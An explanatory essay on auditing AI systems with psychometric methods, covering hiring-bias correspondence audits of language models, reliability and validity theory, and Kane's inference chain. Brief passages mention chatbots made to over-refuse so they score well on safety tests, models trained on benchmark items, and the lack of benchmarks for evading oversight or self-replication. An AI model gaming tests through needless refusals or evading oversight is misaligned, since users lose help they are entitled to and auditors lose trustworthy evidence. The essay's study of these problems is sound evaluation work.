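# Auditing AI systems: what psychological measurement can contribute and what audits can establish

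## What an AI audit involves and the basic terms of psychological testing

An AI audit is an independent assessment of an AI system, or of the organisation behind it, against stated expectations. It aims to hold someone to account for the result. Regulators, law firms, consultancies, journalists, campaign groups and academics all carry out audits. They examine systems such as face classifiers, software that ranks job applicants, and general-purpose chatbots. The practice is young, and AI auditors still largely choose their own methods, whereas financial auditors follow established professional rules.

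Employers have used personality tests to choose staff since the early 1900s, and psychologists have since developed a theory of when a test score can be trusted. An auditor who puts two hundred questions to a chatbot and reports that it is honest is in much the same position as a psychologist who gives an applicant a questionnaire and reports that she is extraverted. Both use a sample of behaviour to infer something they cannot see. Researchers disagree about how much of the psychologists' theory applies to AI.

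### What counts as an audit

Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021), in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, observed that people now apply the word "audit" to almost any empirical study of an algorithm. Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *AI auditing*, offer a tighter definition, close to the one above. Under their definition, the assessors must be separate from the team that built the system, although they may work for the same company. They must name a concrete target, so a study of a toy model that the researchers trained themselves does not qualify. They must also compare the target with expectations to inform a judgement that has consequences, which excludes papers that study fairness in the abstract.

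An evaluation is any test of what an AI system can do or tends to do, and one audit may contain many. Verification is narrower: *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. If a vendor claims that its hiring software never reads an applicant's name, an auditor could verify that claim and also evaluate whether scores shift when the name changes. Auditors commonly do both. Usage varies, however. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for technical examination and uses "assurance" for technical and procedural examination together, partly because "audit" sounds punitive.

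### Who audits, and what they examine

Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, divide audits into three types by the auditor's distance from the company: internal audits, conducted by the company's own employees; cooperative audits, conducted by insiders and outsiders together; and external audits, conducted by fully independent auditors who do not work with the vendor at all. Birhane and colleagues instead classify anyone with a contractual tie to the audited company as an internal auditor, including even the "independent auditors" of the EU's Digital Services Act. This definition draws attention to who selects and pays the auditor. The threefold division has the advantage of distinguishing a hired outside firm from the company's own staff.

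Internal auditors can inspect source code and training data and get faults fixed before release, but outsiders give their findings little credit, in part because companies rarely publish them, as Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) point out in *Can AI be Auditable?*. External auditors are more credible but have less access to the system. Birhane and colleagues add that external auditors who publish their findings risk retaliation from companies.

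Audits also differ in what they examine. *Auditing large language models* (2023) distinguishes audits of governance, the model and the application. In the hiring case, the model might be a general-purpose language model, the application is the screening product a vendor has built around it, and governance covers how the vendor tests the product and decides when to withdraw it. A clean result at one level does not establish that the others are sound. Brundage and colleagues call assuming that it does an "abstraction error". They want auditors of leading AI developers to examine the whole company, since a model can do harm through internal use even if the company never releases it.

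### Origins in studies of discrimination

AI auditing grew out of field studies of racial discrimination. Vecchione and colleagues trace it to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups had no civil rights statutes to invoke and worked with researchers to gather evidence for persuasion. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large audits in which testers went in person to look for homes. Researchers later turned to correspondence studies, in which they send out fictitious applications that are alike in every relevant respect except one signal, such as the applicant's name. In the best known, published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) gives their result as 50 per cent more callbacks for distinctively White names than for distinctively Black ones, a gap of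 about 3.2 percentage points on a base of 6.5 per cent. Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014), in *Auditing Algorithms*, proposed applying the design to online platforms, for instance with programs that pose as users. They noted that this would change the aim. The housing audits had estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an audit of a search engine targets one company, which is likely to fight back. Audits of commercial AI followed, including *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three companies' systems for classifying gender from photographs and found error rates of up to 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women, against at most 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men.

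### The steps of an audit

Suppose an employer uses a program that reads résumés, scores them and passes the best to a recruiter. The auditor first has to choose whether to test the language model inside the screener or the whole screener as the employer runs it, with its own instructions, job description and cut-off. Applicants face the whole screener, but outsiders can often access only the model. Gao and colleagues tested models, telling fourteen of them to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no on whether a candidate should go through to a phone interview. Their results hold for those models under that prompt, and a vendor's product built on one of them could behave differently.

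Next the auditor states the expectation the system should meet. Birhane and colleagues found that auditors' expectations range from loose lists of principles to exact numerical thresholds. For the screener, the expectation might be that two equally qualified applicants should have the same chance of a callback whatever their names. Meeting this expectation would not show whether the qualifications the program rewards are related to the job.

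A measure expresses the expectation as a number. For example, an auditor could use the difference between two groups' callback rates in percentage points, the impact ratio (one group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group), or the number of places an applicant moves in the ranking when only the name changes. These measures can lead to different conclusions from the same data, so an auditor who chooses one after seeing the results has considerable freedom to determine the conclusion.

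An outsider with an ordinary customer account has black-box access, meaning they can submit résumés and read the scores. White-box access also covers the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers it has learned) and activations (the numbers it computes while running). A company may also provide records of real applicants, which neither kind of access includes.

Then the auditor collects data. Gao and colleagues wrote four pairs of résumés for each of 6,006 real job postings, 24,024 pairs in all, identical within each pair except for a distinctively Black or distinctively White name. Pairs in which both candidates get the same answer carry no information about the gap, so everything rests on the pairs that split. For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, the White-named candidate alone got a yes in 953 pairs and the Black-named candidate alone in 443. The difference is 510 pairs,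 or 2.12 per cent of the total. McNemar's test, the standard check for paired data of this kind, compares the two counts b and c:

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 186

If names made no difference, this figure would exceed 3.84 only about one time in twenty, so chance is not a plausible explanation. None of the thirteen later models had a significant gap in favour of White names. Nine had a significant gap in the opposite direction, the largest being 3.01 points. Auditors can therefore infer little about a new model version from an audit of the previous one.

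An auditor who is certain that a gap exists still needs a threshold to decide whether it is too large. Under the four-fifths rule, which US agencies adopted in 1978, an impact ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. Bertrand and Mullainathan's figures give a ratio of roughly 6.5 / 9.7, or 0.67, well below that threshold. GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 2.12 percentage points would give a ratio below 0.8 only if the favoured group's callback rate were below 10.6 per cent. An employer that called back half of its White-named applicants could have the same gap and an impact ratio of 0.96.

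Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, automated much of this sequence in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*. Language models write the matched résumés, a ranking program scores them against a job description, and nine measures each return "pass", "investigate" or "fail". In a demonstration with 100 base candidates and nine demographic variations, the measures of score change and of who stayed on the shortlist were within tolerance throughout. A measure of rank stability and a measure of ranking quality gave borderline results, including one for the neutral résumés. These carried no demographic signal, so at least that flag cannot be evidence of bias. A language model that rewrites a résumé to signal age or disability may also make the candidate look more or less qualified. This risk did not arise in the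 older studies, and the team designed the method to guard against it.

The report should state the scope of the finding. Vecchione and colleagues cite a review of more than 100 audit studies of racial discrimination in hiring, only 13 of which followed applicants as far as a job offer. The rest stopped at the callback, and the review found substantial further discrimination after that point. A finding can also go out of date, and Brundage and colleagues want every audit conclusion to state the conditions it depends on and to expire when those conditions no longer hold.

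The last step is follow-up, and it gets the least support. *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024) catalogued 390 tools for auditors, of which 184 were for identifying and managing standards, 116 for analysing performance and 2 for communicating results. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examined five audits of software that American forensic laboratories use to analyse DNA. The governing standard envisages restricting the software's use wherever testing exposes failures, but none of the five audits set any restrictions. After Gender Shades, by contrast, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini tested the same three companies again in 2018 and found that all three had released new classifiers with much lower error rates on faces other than those of white men, as Communications of the ACM recounts. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not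 covered, still had much higher error rates on those faces. The pattern is consistent with public naming having an effect, though two companies make a small comparison group.

### Constructs, scores and error

A construct is an attribute that people cannot observe directly and must infer from behaviour, such as extraversion, fairness or honesty. Suitability for a job is also a construct, and the résumé screener's score is supposed to reflect it. Reliability is the consistency of scores when something that should not matter changes, such as the day, the rater or the wording. Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support a given interpretation and use of a score, so the same score can be valid for one purpose and worthless for another. Rhea and colleagues describe a failure of validity in which an automated interview program gave the journalist Hilke Schellmann a score for competence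 in English even though she spoke to it only in German or Chinese.

Classical test theory, the oldest formal account of reliability, starts from one equation:

X = T + E

X is the observed score, T the true score and E the error. Rhea and colleagues describe the true score as the value of the underlying construct. The stricter textbook definition is the average score that a person would get over endless repetitions of the test, and the two come apart whenever a test is consistently wrong. On the strict definition, errors average out to zero and have no correlation with true scores, so the variances add up: var(X) = var(T) + var(E). Reliability is the share of the variation in observed scores that comes from true scores:

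reliability = var(T) / var(X)

If a screener's scores have a variance of 100 across applicants, of which 64 comes from true scores and 36 from error, its reliability is 0.64. Nobody can observe the true score T, but an auditor can still find the reliability by taking two measurements of the same applicants, provided that the true scores are the same in both and the errors are equally large and unrelated. The two measurements then share only T, so their covariance is var(T) and their correlation equals the reliability.

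The ratio depends on who takes the test. When applicants are nearly alike, var(T) is smaller and reliability is lower, even though the screener is the same. The relevant population is applicants for a screener and chatbots for a test of chatbot honesty, and there may be only a few dozen chatbots to compare.

### Four kinds of reliability

Measurement error has many sources. Psychologists use "facet" to mean a condition of measurement that can vary, such as the item, the rater, the run or the file format. To estimate each of the usual kinds of reliability, they vary one facet and hold the others constant.

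Test-retest reliability is the consistency of scores over time. To measure it, an auditor submits the same hundred résumés to the screener in March and again in April and correlates the two sets of scores. The interval matters because Gao and colleagues set their models to give the same answer to the same input every time, and under that setting an auditor would learn almost nothing from an immediate repeat.

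Parallel-forms reliability is the consistency of scores across equivalent versions of a test. Rhea and colleagues submitted the same résumés as PDF files and as plain text to Crystal, a commercial program that predicts personality, and it frequently returned different scores for the two formats.

The auditor measures inter-rater reliability by comparing the judgments of different raters. Two people, or two language models, might read the same 500 chatbot conversations and mark which ones contain dangerous advice. If they often disagree, the reported rate of dangerous advice depends on who did the marking.

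Internal consistency is how closely results on the items within one test agree. If forty questions all measure honesty, chatbots that do well on one half should also do well on the other. If they do not, the total score may combine several different things.

High reliability on one facet does not guarantee high reliability on the others. A screener can give the same application identical scores in March and April but a different score when the applicant saves the file in another format.

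### Why reliability is necessary and not sufficient

Employers want a screener's scores to predict something, and psychologists call that outside outcome the criterion. Here it might be performance in the job a year later; call it Y. Error that is pure noise has no correlation with Y, so whatever connection exists between X and Y has to run through T. Writing out the correlation gives:

corr(X, Y) = corr(T, Y) × √reliability

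No correlation can exceed 1, so an observed score's correlation with any criterion cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. With a reliability of 0.64, the maximum is 0.80, even if true scores predict job performance perfectly. If true scores correlate at 0.50 with performance, the observed correlation will be 0.40. Measurement error in the criterion lowers the maximum further. If supervisors' ratings of performance have a reliability of 0.49, the maximum drops to 0.80 × 0.70 = 0.56. These limits assume that the errors are unrelated to the criterion. A fault that distorted both the score and the rating in the same direction could push the observed correlation above the maximum.

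Because this ceiling is the square root of the reliability, even a reliability of 0.25, which most psychologists would consider very poor, permits a correlation of 0.50. Decisions about individuals require higher reliability. In the example, the error has a variance of 36 and so a standard deviation of 6 points. If errors follow the usual bell curve, an applicant whose true score is 70 will score between about 58 and 82 about 95% of the time, so with a cut-off of 75 her callback depends partly on luck. This is why the psychometricians Nunnally and Bernstein, whom Rhea and colleagues cite, accept a reliability of 0.80 for comparing groups but want at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95, for decisions about individuals.

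A reliable measure can still be wrong. A bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too high is perfectly reliable. Its readings also correlate perfectly with true weight, so the error would show up only when someone put a known weight on the scale. Similarly, a screener that took five points off every résumé with a distinctively Black name would be just as consistent, and could pass all four kinds of reliability check. Matched pairs would reveal the bias, because two résumés that differ only in the name should get the same score.

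### Four views of what makes an audit worth relying on

Many authors hold more than one of the main positions on auditing. Some researchers hold that an audit is a form of measurement, so auditors should provide the same evidence of reliability and validity that psychologists require of a test. Critics of borrowed tests reply that a questionnaire made for people may not measure the same attribute in a language model, because a model can give the same answers as a person without having that attribute. Advocates of fixed rules want auditors to check systems against a stated requirement, such as the four-fifths rule, so that different auditors reach the same verdict and a regulator can act on it. Others, including Brundage and colleagues, put the auditor's independence and access first, because better measurement cannot make up for evidence that the company has withheld.

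## The case for holding audits to the standards of psychological tests

An auditor who calls a chatbot honest after a few hundred questions is also making a claim about questions nobody has asked yet and people the auditor has never met. Researchers who want audits to meet the standards of psychological testing start from this gap between what was tested and what is claimed. The auditor cannot avoid making the broader claim, because a regulator or a hospital will act on the word "honest" whether or not the auditor has given any reason to think that the answers support it.

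Auditors have good reason to borrow from psychologists, who have often found that a sensible-looking test measured something other than what was intended. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) describes a test of reasoning about data whose scores also depended heavily on how readily a person answered "probably true" rather than "certainly true", whatever the question. The paper also describes empathy tests that scored people on how well they predicted someone else's questionnaire answers. A mathematical analysis showed that these scores depended partly on how the test-taker saw people in general, so a high score was not evidence of insight into any particular person. Reading the questions would not have exposed either fault. A chatbot that hedges every answer could distort an honesty test in much the same way.

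*Validity of Psychological Assessment* (Messick, 1995) extends validity theory beyond people. It applies the theory to any summary of consistent behaviour and lists "objects or institutions" among the things a score can describe. By that definition, the rate at which a chatbot gives dangerous advice is a score, and an auditor who interprets it should give readers the same evidence a psychologist would have to give.

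### How psychologists build the evidence

Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what research a publisher should do before releasing a test. Cronbach and Meehl served on it, and their paper explains the committee's main innovation, construct validity, alongside the older kinds of evidence.

Content evidence shows that the questions are a fair sample of the behaviour at issue. The tester defines the whole range of possible questions and samples from it systematically. For a test of mental-health advice, the tester would list conditions, kinds of user and kinds of request, then draw questions from each combination. Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026), in *Curbside Chatbots*, observe that existing tests concentrate on detecting suicide risk, making diagnoses, following treatment guidelines and passing licensing examinations. A chatbot could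 do well on all these tests and still give poor advice to a man whose wife has stopped getting out of bed.

Criterion evidence is a correlation between test scores and an outcome outside the test. Psychologists call it predictive if the outcome is measured later and concurrent if both are measured at about the same time. An employer who doesn't care how well applicants arrange blocks may still use a block test if the scores predict something the employer does care about.

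Often no available outcome is accurate enough to serve as the criterion. A psychiatrist's rating of how rigid a patient is, for example, may be no more accurate than the test it is meant to check. The tester then has to rely on a pattern of results. Convergent evidence shows that the scores correlate with other signs of the same construct, and discriminant evidence shows that they do not correlate with signs of a different one. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test that correlates at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Only anxiety explains the full pattern found in further studies, where the scores correlate at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, at 0.68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims.

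Sometimes a tester can put bounds on how much of the variance in test scores reflects the construct. Suppose creativity is defined as independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates at 0.40 with an arithmetic test. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance the two tests have in common, so at least 16 per cent of the creativity test's reliable variance is unrelated to creativity. If the test also correlates at 0.60 with a laboratory puzzle that requires some creativity, 36 per cent is a tentative lower bound on the share that reflects creativity, and the true share seems to lie between 36 and 84 per cent. An auditor could apply the same method to chatbots. If honesty is defined as separate from knowledge, and chatbots' honesty scores correlated at 0.80 with their scores on a general knowledge quiz, at least 64 per cent of the reliable variance in the honesty scores would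 be irrelevant to honesty.

These inferences only work if the tester has stated how the construct should relate to other things. Cronbach and Meehl called these relations a nomological network and held that a construct gets its meaning only from its place in one. Two people who disagree about the network cannot agree on the evidence. If one takes "aggressiveness" to mean open assault and the other includes suppressed hostility, the results that persuade the second that a test measures aggressiveness will persuade the first that it does not. Auditors have the same problem with "safe". One reader takes it to mean that a chatbot never gives dangerous instructions, while another also expects the chatbot to offer a person in trouble more than a disclaimer. A chatbot that refuses every question about medication meets the first definition but may fail the second.

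A failed prediction is also ambiguous, because the test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the study may have been flawed. Test developers are free to suspect the theory, but Cronbach and Meehl put the burden of proof on the test for anyone who wants to use it. They also warned against asking whether a test as a whole is valid: "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

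### Disputes over what "valid" means

Messick, a researcher at the Educational Testing Service in the United States, argued that content, criterion and construct evidence all bear on the same question of what a score means. He thought every test faces two threats to some degree. A test can be too narrow and leave out part of the construct (construct underrepresentation). It can also pick up something extraneous (construct-irrelevant variance). For example, difficult wording in a science test lowers the scores of poor readers who know the science, and a familiar passage in a reading test raises the scores of pupils who have already studied it. A language model trained on a benchmark's questions has the same unearned advantage as those pupils.

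More controversially, Messick counted the social consequences of testing as evidence about validity, but he held harm against a test only when it came from a fault in the measurement. If a résumé screener rejects more applicants from one group because it rewards vocabulary that the job does not need, the harm counts against its validity. If the rejections reflect a real difference in a skill that the job requires, Messick regarded the harm as a problem of social policy. An auditor who finds a gap between groups therefore has to work out its source before calling the screener invalid.

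*Test Validity and the Ethics of Assessment* (Messick, 1979) treats the adequacy of a test as a scientific question and the appropriateness of its use as an ethical one. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, wants to keep those questions apart. He argues that psychologists have used the word "validity" for two incompatible concerns, and that both theory and practice have suffered as a result. The separation partly suits auditors, who can establish that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in 2 per cent of cases without deciding whether a clinic should use it. But under the definition Birhane and colleagues use, an audit has to inform a judgement with consequences. Auditors will therefore usually need to argue both what their results mean and whether the system's use is justified, though they can make the two arguments separately.

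Denny Borsboom and two colleagues rejected much of this tradition in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). They argued that a test is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in the scores. A thermometer is valid because temperature exists and makes the mercury expand, and it was valid before anyone had gathered evidence about it. On this view, correlations can be evidence that a test is valid, but they don't make it valid. If nothing inside a language model corresponds to honesty, an honesty test for language models is invalid however well its scores correlate with other scores. This condition is strict, but auditors with white-box access can alter a model's internal activations and see whether the scores change, which is rarely possible with people.

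Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) offers a procedure that an auditor can follow without settling these disputes. The tester writes out every inference that leads from the observed answers to the final decision, then evaluates each one. Kane considers an interpretation valid if it is clearly stated, its chain of inferences is complete and coherent, and its assumptions are plausible. Practitioners have welcomed the procedure. A contributor to the Center for Assessment's *Exploring Validity Theory in Practice* calls it a practical framework for deciding which claims need evidence, and complains that people in the field still spend too much time parsing Messick's words.

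A weakness of this procedure is that the tester chooses which claims to write down. A vendor can state only modest claims, defend them all, and still make stronger, undefended claims in its sales brochure. An independent auditor can correct for this by starting from the claims that buyers rely on.

### How the theory entered AI auditing

An AI system can be either a test or a test-taker. A résumé screener is a test that applicants take, so psychologists' standards for tests apply to it directly rather than by analogy. The psychologists Richard Landers and Tara Behrend developed this argument in *Auditing the AI Auditors* (*American Psychologist*). Their "psychological audit" covers AI systems that make predictions about people and has 12 components in three groups.

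Six of the framework's components concern the model: its source data, design, development, features, processes and outputs. Three concern how users, people affected by its decisions, and outside observers understand the system. Here auditors would check whether a vendor's description matches what the model does, for example whether an intelligence test really predicts performance (Borthwick, 2023, *Who is watching the artificial intelligence?*). The remaining three, which apply to all the others, are the cultural context, respect for the people affected, and the quality of the research behind the developer's claims. Landers and Behrend want internal auditors to use the framework during development and independent external auditors to use it afterwards (Erdman, 2022, *Meaningful Standards for Auditing High-Stakes Artificial Intelligence*). Landers told Erdman that many start-ups do not know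 the ethical and legal standards that already govern hiring by algorithm, and sometimes harm people as a result. Auditors can use the framework to decide what to examine, but in 2022 its designers still hoped to develop more precise standards for particular uses.

Other researchers applied validity theory to the auditors' own measures. Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach did so for fairness in *Measurement and Fairness*, and Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, credits them with showing that fairness metrics routinely measure something other than their stated targets. For example, a screener that chose applicants at random would have an impact ratio close to 1, the best possible value, but a well-qualified applicant it rejected might consider the process unfair. For language models, van der Wal, Bachmann and colleagues, in *Undesirable Biases in NLP*, argue that measures of bias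 have serious problems, that it is often unclear what they measure, and that their designers should check construct validity and reliability. A simple check would be to score the same models on two measures of racial bias. If the two measures give different models the worst scores, at least one measure is faulty, or "racial bias" covers more than one thing.

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) turned the theory into a procedure for deciding how much evidence a claim needs. It starts with a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Someone might conclude that the system can also answer linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The textbook claim is about a criterion, which an evaluator can measure directly, while the claim about reasoning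 is about a construct, which has to be inferred. The wider the gap between what the evaluator measured and what the claim is about, the more evidence the claim needs.

If the claim is about what was measured, such as accuracy on multiple-choice science questions, the evaluator mainly has to show that the questions cover the subject and that the result holds in other settings. If it is about a different criterion, the evaluator has to show that the measured result predicts it. If it is about a construct, the evaluator needs convergent and discriminant evidence and a nomological network, which Salaudeen and colleagues concede nobody has yet worked out for AI. Their own example suggests that even the smaller gaps are easy to underestimate. They consider it reasonable to infer performance in linear algebra from performance on Olympiad problems because those problems often involve it, but the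 Olympiad's setters avoid university mathematics, so the inference would need checking.

### One claim, step by step

Kane's method divides the claim "this chatbot gives safe mental-health advice" into four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. An auditor might send the chatbot 1,000 questions and use a language model to flag the dangerous replies.

To score a model's replies, an auditor needs a definition of "dangerous" that clinicians accept and evidence that the judge applies it correctly. The definition is often harder to get. Flathers and colleagues audited the treatments that 41 language models recommend. Experts disagree about which treatments suit which cases, so the researchers worked without an answer key. They recorded what the models recommended but did not judge whether it was right, except for a few treatments known to be harmful. Their results can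 therefore show how the models differ, but generally not which are safe.

The judge can also mislead while appearing accurate. Suppose that 20 of the 1,000 replies are dangerous, and that the judge catches 80 per cent of those and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the safe ones:

flagged replies = 0.80 × 20 + 0.02 × 980 = 16 + 19.6 ≈ 36

The audit reports a danger rate of 3.6 per cent when the true rate is 2 per cent, and more than half of the flagged replies are harmless. Yet the judge is right about 97.6 per cent of all replies, which would look excellent in a report. Dangerous replies are rare, so a random sample of the judge's work will contain few of them. Flathers and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by having two people code each of 300 responses and including extra responses that the judge had classified as advising against a treatment or giving mixed advice.

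Generalisation is the step from these questions to all the similar questions that could have been on the test. If none of the 1,000 replies had been dangerous, a standard rule of thumb would put the upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval at 3/1,000, or 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a service with a million such conversations a week could still give up to 3,000 dangerous replies a week. The rule also assumes that the auditor drew the questions independently and at random from everything that users ask, which auditors can seldom do. Flathers and colleagues collected 855 responses from each model, but these came from only 19 written cases, each in three versions with five questions and three repeats. For a claim about conditions outside the set, the relevant sample is closer to 19 than to 855.

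The models' advice also varied with the speaker. In the three versions, a clinician described a patient, a relative described a loved one, or a person described their own symptoms. Many models gave clinicians something like a professional consultation and gave everyone else simpler, more hedged advice. An auditor who tested only the clinician's version could not generalise the results to patients. The versions also differed in style, since the clinicians named the diagnosis in clipped notes and the patients made spelling mistakes, so the difference in advice might come from the writing as much as from the speaker's role.

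Extrapolation is the inference from test results to real use, and audits tend to have the least evidence for it. Flathers and colleagues sent single messages through the developers' programming interfaces with no added instructions. A distressed person may talk for an hour to a commercial app, whose maker will usually have added instructions to the model. To support the extrapolation, an auditor would need logs of real conversations and, ideally, some record of what people did after reading the advice. Studies that compare test scores with such outcomes are the most direct evidence. Simulated users are a common substitute, but Caban reports an experiment in which the success rates of AI customer-service agents varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. The simulations also understated the agents' performance on hard tasks and overstated it on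 moderately difficult ones.

The decision is the step from an estimate to an action, such as letting a clinic offer the chatbot to patients. It needs a justified threshold. A danger rate of 0.3 per cent could be unacceptable if patients would otherwise see a therapist within days, but an improvement if they would otherwise ask a worse chatbot. The auditor also has to consider how the threshold will affect the product. A developer can lower the danger rate by making the chatbot refuse more questions, and the chatbot would then score better on a test that counts only dangerous replies. Finally, the product may change. Flathers and colleagues could pin only five of the 41 models they audited to a dated version, and developers could update some of the others without notice.

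Each step depends on the one before it, so strong evidence for one cannot make up for a failure in another. An auditor with an excellent judge and a careful sample of questions still knows little about safety in use without evidence connecting the test to real conversations.

### How current instruments fare

Much of the evidence in AI evaluations comes from benchmarks, the standard sets of questions or tasks that developers use to compare models. Their coverage is uneven. Caban describes an analysis that mapped 194,955 benchmark questions to the categories of model behaviour relevant to the EU's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6 per cent concerned models' tendency to make things up and 31.2 per cent concerned unreliable performance. No question covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development, the capabilities that feature most in scenarios where people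 lose control of an AI system.

In Messick's terms, this is construct underrepresentation on a large scale. It matters legally because, as Salaudeen and colleagues point out, Article 51 of the Act refers to benchmarks as indicators for classifying models by systemic risk. However, a single well-designed task could reveal more about self-replication than 10,000 questions, and evaluators would be more likely to use a task. The figures show that public question sets cannot support a claim about loss of control, but evaluators may have tested for it in other ways.

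Instruments that do use tasks also have problems. Caban cites a preprint on ten popular benchmarks for agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step work such as booking a flight. Seven of the benchmarks had flawed tasks, seven had flaws in how they determined success, and all ten had gaps in their reporting. An agent that did nothing passed 38 per cent of one set of airline tasks. In Caban's own survey of 55 papers on evaluating agents, 26 gave no chance-corrected statistic for agreement between raters. He chose the papers partly to illustrate known failures, so the proportion in the field as a whole could be lower.

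Caban also argues that the losses multiply. If an evaluation keeps 70 per cent of its validity when someone generates the tasks, 80 per cent when a program simulates the users and 75 per cent when a judge scores the results, then at most 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42 per cent remains. He presents the formula as a heuristic, and it correctly reflects that a conclusion resting on several uncertain inferences is weaker than any one of them. The percentages are harder to defend. Cronbach and Meehl thought that construct validity could not generally be expressed as a single coefficient, and it is not clear what anyone could conclude from an evaluation with 42 per cent of its validity.

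### Validation and the pace of new models

Critics object that validating audits the way psychologists validate tests takes too long. Cronbach and Meehl cite as one success a vocational interest questionnaire whose author found that most students with high scores for engineering were working as engineers 19 years later. A developer may replace a chatbot within weeks, so by the time an auditor had followed users for even a year, the findings would describe a product that was no longer available.

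The small number of models is a further obstacle, because convergent and discriminant evidence consists of correlations across test-takers. Flathers and colleagues audited 41 models, and with a sample of that size a correlation of 0.50 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.23 to 0.70. That calculation assumes that the models are independent of each other, but the 41 models came from eight developers.

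Psychologists have not always met the standard themselves. Replication Index (2019), a blog on research methods in psychology, argued that most published psychological measures lack proper validation and that the criteria for validity remain unclear. Holding auditors to what psychologists do in practice, rather than to what their theory requires, may therefore be a low standard.

Defenders of the standard reply that the evidence should be in proportion to the claim. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a test which fails to measure its intended construct can still support a narrower claim. The claim "This version gave no dangerous reply to these 1,000 questions in September" needs little more than a sound scoring procedure. Messick allowed testers to omit some kinds of evidence, for instance when samples are too small for a criterion study, if the remaining evidence makes a compelling argument.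 In *Validity of Test Interpretation and Use* (1990), he described validity as a matter of degree that changes with new findings, so an auditor can publish a limited claim now and extend it later.

Much of the work also carries over from one model to the next. Auditors can reuse a definition of dangerous advice that clinicians have agreed on, a sampling plan and a set of human-coded replies for checking the judge, although they have to recheck the judge if a new model writes in a different style. Flathers and colleagues designed their audit for reuse, with numbered versions of their treatment lists that they can extend after each round. Evidence that test scores predict behaviour in use carries over less well, because a new model may have learned to do well on the test in a different way.

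It matters even more whether the audit claims that a system is unsafe or that it is safe. To show that a chatbot can give dangerous advice, an auditor needs only one reply that clinicians agree is dangerous. That takes an afternoon, and the result holds regardless of how the auditor sampled the replies. To show that the chatbot is safe, the auditor needs all four of Kane's steps. Auditors can therefore report failures quickly but need more time before certifying a system as safe. Cronbach and Meehl similarly thought that a test without adequate validation could suggest things to investigate but could not justify a final decision about anyone.

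This reply is convincing within its limits, but it shifts the burden to people who need broad claims. A clinic deciding whether to offer a chatbot to its patients cannot do much with a finding about 1,000 questions in September. It will either wait for better evidence or read the narrow finding as a broad one, and vendors have a strong incentive to encourage the broad reading.

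## The case against using tests made for people on AI systems

An auditor who wants validated evidence but has no time to gather it might use a test that psychologists have already validated. Many researchers have given language models personality questionnaires, intelligence tests and scales of sexist attitudes, and reported the scores much as they would report a person's.

Critics of using human tests on AI systems mostly accept psychometrics, the science of building and checking psychological tests. They object to giving a chatbot a questionnaire written for people and interpreting its score as if a person had earned it. Most of them want more use of psychologists' methods to build new tests for AI systems. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics*, recommend these methods but warn against reusing human questionnaires. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues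 (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, agree. They compare using human tests on AI to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm, where the monitor may display a number, but the number doesn't mean what it would for a person.

Comparing a chatbot's personality test to taking a robot arm's pulse assumes that the chatbot has nothing like a personality, which is still in dispute. A better argument, which researchers can check against data, starts from how psychologists score questionnaires.

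### What a questionnaire score assumes

Most of the questionnaires in these studies measure the "Big Five" personality traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Each trait has its own set of statements, which psychologists call items, and people rate how far they agree with each. A factor model describes how the answers depend on the trait:

X_i = τ_i + λ_i ξ + ε_i

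X_i is the answer to item i, and ξ is the person's level of the trait, with zero as the average. The intercept τ_i is the expected answer from an average person. The loading λ_i is how much the answer changes when the trait rises by one unit, and ε_i covers everything else that affects the answer. Nobody can observe ξ, so psychologists estimate the intercepts and loadings from how answers to different items vary together across many people. For example, people who call themselves talkative also tend to say they enjoy parties, and in the model, extraversion accounts for this.

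The estimates describe the population that supplied the answers. For the Big Five Inventory-2, a widely used questionnaire of 60 items, that population was English-speaking adults. Before psychologists use a test on a new group, they check for measurement invariance, which William Meredith defined in 1993:

F(X | ξ, g) = F(X | ξ)

F is the distribution of answers and g is the group. If the test is invariant, people with the same level of the trait have the same chance of giving each answer, whichever group they belong to. Psychologists usually check this in steps, each adding a requirement to the one before.

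| Level of invariance | What must be the same in both groups | What it allows a tester to compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items load on which trait | The general structure of the answers |
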